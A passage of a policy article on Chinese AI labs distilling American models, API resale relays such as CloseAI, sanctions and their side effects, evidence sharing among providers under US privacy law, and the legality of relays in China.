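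An article in Lawfare objects that sanctions are based on the assumption that Chinese AI companies are independent actors choosing to break rules. These companies have passed through a state registration system that selects for compliance with government standards, so outside pressure may not change their behaviour much. The argument is useful but incomplete, because a company can follow Beijing's rules and still care about losing foreign customers or computing power.

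Privacy law limits how far American companies can share evidence. The Stored Communications Act restricts when a provider may disclose customers' messages and records. An exception allows disclosure to protect the provider's own rights or property, but whether it covers sharing across the industry is unsettled. Remler and Hayum want the government to confirm that companies may share account indicators and hashes of prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so two companies can find matching prompts without showing each other the words. Changing one word changes an ordinary hash, and Anthropic has described campaigns that varied their prompts. Hashes that also match similar text would catch more of these campaigns but might link more innocent customers. The BLADE Act would protect confidential information from providers against publication, but it has no comparable protection for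 their customers.

Sanctions could also hurt people who have broken no rules. American companies can face penalties for serving a blocked customer, even unknowingly, so a provider might close any account that looked like it belonged to a relay. Sanctions on the labs would also affect businesses that lawfully use their models, including those that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer on their clouds. Just Security adds that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, as it has done before.

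None of this makes distillation itself illegal. OpenAI sells tools that let customers do it with permission, and the BLADE Act describes authorised training as a legitimate research method and excludes it. The provider therefore has a lot of influence over what the law punishes, because its terms can determine whether the same experiment is lawful or sanctionable.

*The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) objects that Washington calls it fair use when American labs train on the world's writing, but a "malicious attack" when Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models. Just Security replies that the campaigns used fraudulent accounts and that American courts can deal with copyright infringement by American labs. This reply works against someone who lied to get access, but is weaker against someone who trained on answers that other people had posted online, as several groups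 did with ChatGPT in 2023.

### Relays under Chinese law

Relays are also illegal in China, because AI services there must register and pass a security assessment. But most go unpunished, as do some small businesses that skip registration, according to Qian. She says larger businesses face more risk, and that the government currently has little motivation to stop developers from using American models. The trade's legality has been uncertain since at least February 2023, when Beijing News warned in a headline that reselling ChatGPT might be an illegal business operation.

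Some large relays nevertheless operate openly. Remler and Hayum report that CloseAI advertises itself as Asia's largest business relay and claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients. It also lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary expenses. The client list is the company's own advertising, but CloseAI would probably not publish it if it feared a police raid. A US House committee found that CloseAI's traffic ran over the networks of the state-owned companies China Telecom and China Unicom.

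This makes Chinese cooperation with an American investigation unlikely, even though both countries' rules forbid the service. Beijing would have to help the United States enforce a ban on Chinese customers and deprive its own developers of tools they want. It has a better reason to act against the data leaks, because relay customers' code and documents end up on American servers. If China cracks down, it may therefore close the relays that handle sensitive work or sell customers' data, and leave alone those that only provide access to Claude.
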